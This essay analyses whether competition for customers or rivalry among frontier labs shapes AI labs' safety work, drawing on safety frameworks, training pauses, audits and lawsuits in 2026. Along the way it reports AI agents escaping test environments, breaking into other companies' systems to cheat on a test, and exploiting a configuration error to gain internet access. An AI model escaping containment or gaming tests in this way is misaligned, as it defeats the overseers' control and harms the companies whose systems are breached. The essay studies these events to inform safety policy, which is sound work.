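If product teams and frontier safety teams share a budget, frontier safety effort should fall when competition for customers increases. If faults spread through shared models, a model should do worse on frontier safety tests after training for commercial use. If the law connects the races, frontier safeguards should get stronger after a product harms consumers. But if only rivalry at the frontier matters, a lab's frontier safety should depend on what other frontier labs do, not on trouble with its products.

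### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the think tank GovAI. GovAI worries that other labs will use Anthropic's latest changes to its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

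OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If another frontier developer releases a model that is dangerous in one of these areas and lacks comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

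Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses only 60 percent. Attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so OpenAI might add little risk by lowering its refusal rate to 90 percent, though it could not drop to 60. A clause like this lets careful labs weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful lab, but not below it.

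Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but that this has not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals did not match them.

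The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. Whether the company adopts the protections may depend on whether other organizations in the field adopt similar ones.

| Lab | Rivals that count | What the lab may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A frontier developer with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards | Relax its safeguards against that danger | Must announce it and stay more protective than the rival |
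| Anthropic | Other developers of highly capable models | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Must publish a comparison with rivals if it relies on their risks to justify its own |
| Google DeepMind | Organizations across the field | Hold back some protections | No detailed test |

All three clauses concern frontier development. None lets a lab cut safeguards because a competitor sells a cheaper chatbot, so frontier rivalry explains them well. But a company may release a powerful model for free mainly to win business customers. If that model has weak safeguards, its release could permit OpenAI to relax its own safeguards, and the race for customers would then have affected safety at the frontier.

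The policy also requires Anthropic to set public safety goals. Anthropic acknowledges that pursuing them sometimes involves sacrifices and may conflict with short-term business needs. This supports the idea of a shared budget, though Anthropic does not describe a case in which safety gave way to business needs. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly.

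The clause with the most immediate effect commits Anthropic to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The threshold for "highly capable" includes AI research that doubles the rate of progress. In an amended filing to investors on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected.

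A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's on an index that combines many benchmarks. Benchmarks can't establish which lab is ahead internally, but with a rival that close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. Its strongest promise to wait therefore probably does not apply. This fits models of races in which a lab slows down only when it can without losing its place.

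### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored those jobs one at a time as it secured them.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and this finding as the reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, Harrison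 Dupré (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

If rivalry between frontier labs were the only influence, we would expect OpenAI not to pause. Yet it accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, while Anthropic, its closest rival, kept going. Anthropic had argued four days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since both labs were in the same race, the race cannot explain why only one paused. The break-in is a better explanation, although Anthropic's models had also entered other companies' systems during tests that summer.

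The pause may also have helped OpenAI compete for staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. If Freedman is right, competition at the frontier gives labs a reason to be careful, because they need scarce researchers to compete.

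OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It increased this spending in a quarter when labs were competing hard on price and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That counts against a simple version of the budget prediction, in which tougher competition for customers always reduces frontier safety. But an accident happened at the same time, so competition could still have kept the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been.

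Competition may also have shortened the pause. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies typically commit developers to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and was still rewriting it on August 18. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company released it two days later. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release, so it may simply have finished the necessary work. Its public statements don't show whether it would have waited longer without a rival.

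OpenAI's second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This time, OpenAI's own monitors detected the access. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. After both frontier accidents, OpenAI became more cautious without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

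The accidents also revealed a gap in safeguards between models that customers use and models that only staff use. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of GovAI thinks such practices may have contributed to some of the incidents, though Chan did not name any.

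This is what one would expect of a company in both a product race and a frontier race, since customers see only the products. A more innocent explanation, given in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is that the company reduced the safeguards to measure the full danger of its models. Testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything. That would justify removing the refusals, but it is a weak reason to leave out monitoring or secure isolation.

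### Missing tests after commercial training

Checking the prediction about shared models requires test results from before and after each model's commercial training, and labs don't usually publish both. Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Both fit the finding that models can learn to misbehave broadly from training tasks on which they can cheat, but neither links the misbehaviour to training for a product.

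OpenAI's framework makes such a connection hard to find. If a model was below the "High" danger level, a version OpenAI fine-tunes from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable. This is sensible for risks that depend on what a model can do, since a customer-service version of a weak model is still weak. But emergent misalignment changes how a model behaves without making it more capable. A company could follow this rule, train a model on careless commercial data and never repeat the test that would reveal the misalignment.

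The framework also excludes some harms from applications. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it covers, because it reserves the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles political manipulation through its product rules instead. Later that month, it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. Afterwards it promised new product rules that would treat problems with honesty and personality as grounds for blocking a release, but it left the framework unchanged and was still using it to judge Astra 16 months later.

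### Calls to slow down

Three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at top speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

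Sam Altman expected companies to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). By September 12, the heads of four labs had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down.

Rivalry between frontier labs explains why these leaders want a rule for everyone instead of slowing down alone. OpenAI wants labs to act together and governments to change the labs' incentives. The summer's accidents and the new models' abilities are more likely than rivalry to explain why the calls came in September, since the same labs had been racing for years.

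Calling for legislation is much easier than pausing, and the call is more convincing when a company also puts it into a bill. Discussing Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A company that only wanted to look careful would do the same, so a better test is whether its lobbyists support a bill that would delay its next model.

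Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's answer, that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He was talking about the race between states, whereas the labs' leaders mostly feared losing to each other or losing control of their models. An American rule that slowed all American labs equally would address the leaders' fear of losing to each other, but not Bessent's concern about China.

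### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

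OpenAI's announcement came a month after Anthropic's, so rivalry may have encouraged it to match Anthropic's precaution. Companies about to sell shares also have a reason to reassure investors, and both labs had accidents to explain. So frontier rivalry alone can't account for the evaluators.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts about such groups because some have close ties to the industry and draw on the same investors and funders. METR's early work at Anthropic is some evidence of independence. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show outsiders why it reached its conclusions.

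### Moonshot gives up some skill at hacking

The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

A lab that cared only about its rank at the frontier would have kept those points. But Moonshot also competes to have businesses adopt its models, and most of them don't need a model that can attack computer systems. The loss was small in that market. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

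Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which makes leaving out the material more important, because a developer cannot add a filter to copies that other people already have. Leaving it out also need not delay a release, so it is easier than giving up speed. Moonshot's choice is therefore good evidence that a lab which is behind will take a precaution that doesn't slow it down, but weak evidence that it would delay a release for safety.

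Other Chinese companies became more careful at about the same time. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only about 31 (3.6 percent) came with a safety report published by the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside tests, and DeepSeek has commissioned a study of whether one of its models could escape human control. Chinese officials were also planning a law covering the whole life of an AI system. Moonshot may have been responding to these officials, to buyers abroad or to the accidents in America.

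### An accord that leaves speed free

OpenAI was in its second pause when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Reuters reported in December that the signatories have until the end of the year to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

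Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it does not limit how much computing power a lab puts into research on stronger models. Suppose an audit costs each lab $50 million a year. A lab that moves another thousand chips to research still reaches the next model sooner and pays the same for its audit, so it has as much reason to hurry as before. In Gan's model, audits can still reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety.

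This seems right for audits that examine a lab's work while it continues. An auditor who could stop a training run until the lab produced enough evidence would also affect the lab's speed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the signing, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the standards included such a requirement for every signatory, the accord would work partly like a common delay. Labs that hadn't signed, including all the Chinese ones, could still go ahead.

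Rivalry among the frontier labs can explain why they signed together, but not why Nvidia signed, since it sells chips to several of them and benefits when they all buy more. Nvidia presumably had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with the government.

### Laws about the frontier and harm to consumers

Several laws regulate frontier development directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models regulated by California's law and the European Union's AI Act. These laws probably strengthen frontier safeguards, but they are not evidence of a spillover from chatbots unless they were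 passed because of harm to chatbot users, and California's law is mainly about catastrophic risks.

The order of events in 2026 also provides little evidence of a legal spillover. Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users in June, and the company introduced a version for teenagers in August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company announced new controls on frontier training in August. In both cases the new safeguards matched the harm that preceded them. OpenAI's August statement mentions the break-in and Astra's abilities, but not the lawsuits over chatbots. The omission is not decisive, because a company might avoid mentioning a lawsuit that had influenced it.

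In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court to order better safeguards. The suit could make frontier development safer, but it too concerns accidents at a frontier lab. OpenAI had introduced many of its new controls before California sued.

### Labs with different sources of income

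If customers shape frontier safety, labs that sell to different customers should differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The table sorts the companies by their main source of money at the time.

| Main source of money in mid-2025 | Company and grade |
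|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | OpenAI C |
| Businesses and public bodies | Anthropic C+, Zhipu F |
| Advertising | Google DeepMind C−, Meta D |
| Investors or a wealthy owner | xAI D, DeepSeek F |

Anthropic's first place fits the argument that business customers can test a model and demand reliability. But Zhipu, a Chinese company, also sold mainly to organizations and got an F. Google and Meta both made most of their money from advertising, yet their grades were clearly different. The companies that depended on investors or an owner did poorly, so not relying on customers does not seem to be enough to make a lab careful.

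Other differences could easily explain the grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, before their company had any customers, so their concern about safety may have shaped how the company earns money, rather than resulted from it. The index also gives credit for publishing information, which American companies did more often than Chinese ones. It did not grade labs without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, which would have been the best examples of companies funded only by investors. The grades are also more than a year old, and several of the Chinese companies have published more since.

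### Why the evidence cannot settle the cause

There are too few frontier labs for a simple comparison to prove much. Suppose competition for consumers gets tougher for two of four labs, and both cut frontier safety more than the other two. There are six ways to choose two labs from four, so if competition had no effect, this pattern would appear by chance one time in six. With three affected labs out of six, the chance would be one in 20, but it is hard to find six labs equally close to the frontier.

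Secrecy currently makes even this comparison impossible. Anthropic estimates that 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety, but the estimate covers a single week, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the share rises or falls when a competitor cuts its prices. Counting published safety reports does not solve the problem, because a lab can publish more reports while doing less testing.

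Many things also changed at once. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its chatbot, had a serious accident, had a model at a new level of danger, lost senior staff and prepared to sell shares. Any of these could have affected its safety effort. Anthropic's new policy on rivals took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. The policy states a different reason, and a company is unlikely to write such a document in a day, but an outsider with only the dates could easily connect the two.

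### A study that could separate the routes

Evaluators who already work inside the labs could collect the missing figures. Each week, they would record how much computing power and staff time goes to frontier safety, and whether any frontier test ends earlier than planned. They would then look at how these records change after an unexpected event in the product race, such as a competitor's price cut. The release of a stronger model would be a poor choice of event because it increases the pressure in both races.

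The study would compare labs that depend heavily on the affected customers with labs that don't. If safety's share of computing power fell from 6 to 4.5 percent in the first group and from 6 to 5.5 percent in the second, the product race would account for about one percentage point of the first group's drop, provided the share would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. Repeating the comparison over many events would make up for the small number of labs. If the first group's safety share fell relative to the second's after 15 of 20 independent events, chance alone would produce 15 or more such falls only about 2 percent of the time.

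A lab could test the budget route more directly by randomly selecting half of its minor product updates for two extra weeks of checking. Its evaluators would then see whether frontier testing shrank during those weeks. This would show whether the two kinds of safety work compete, without waiting for a rival to act.

The route through shared models is the easiest to study, because one lab could do it alone. The lab would make two copies of a model, train one for a product, and give the other the same amount of neutral training. An evaluator who did not know which was which would run the same frontier safety tests on both. Repeating this with different products would show which kinds of commercial training, if any, damage safety.

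The legal route would remain the hardest to study. States tend to sue companies that have already had trouble, and those companies might have become more careful anyway. Many courts assign judges at random, so researchers could in principle compare labs that drew a strict judge with labs that drew a lenient one. With so few frontier labs and cases, such a comparison would take many years.
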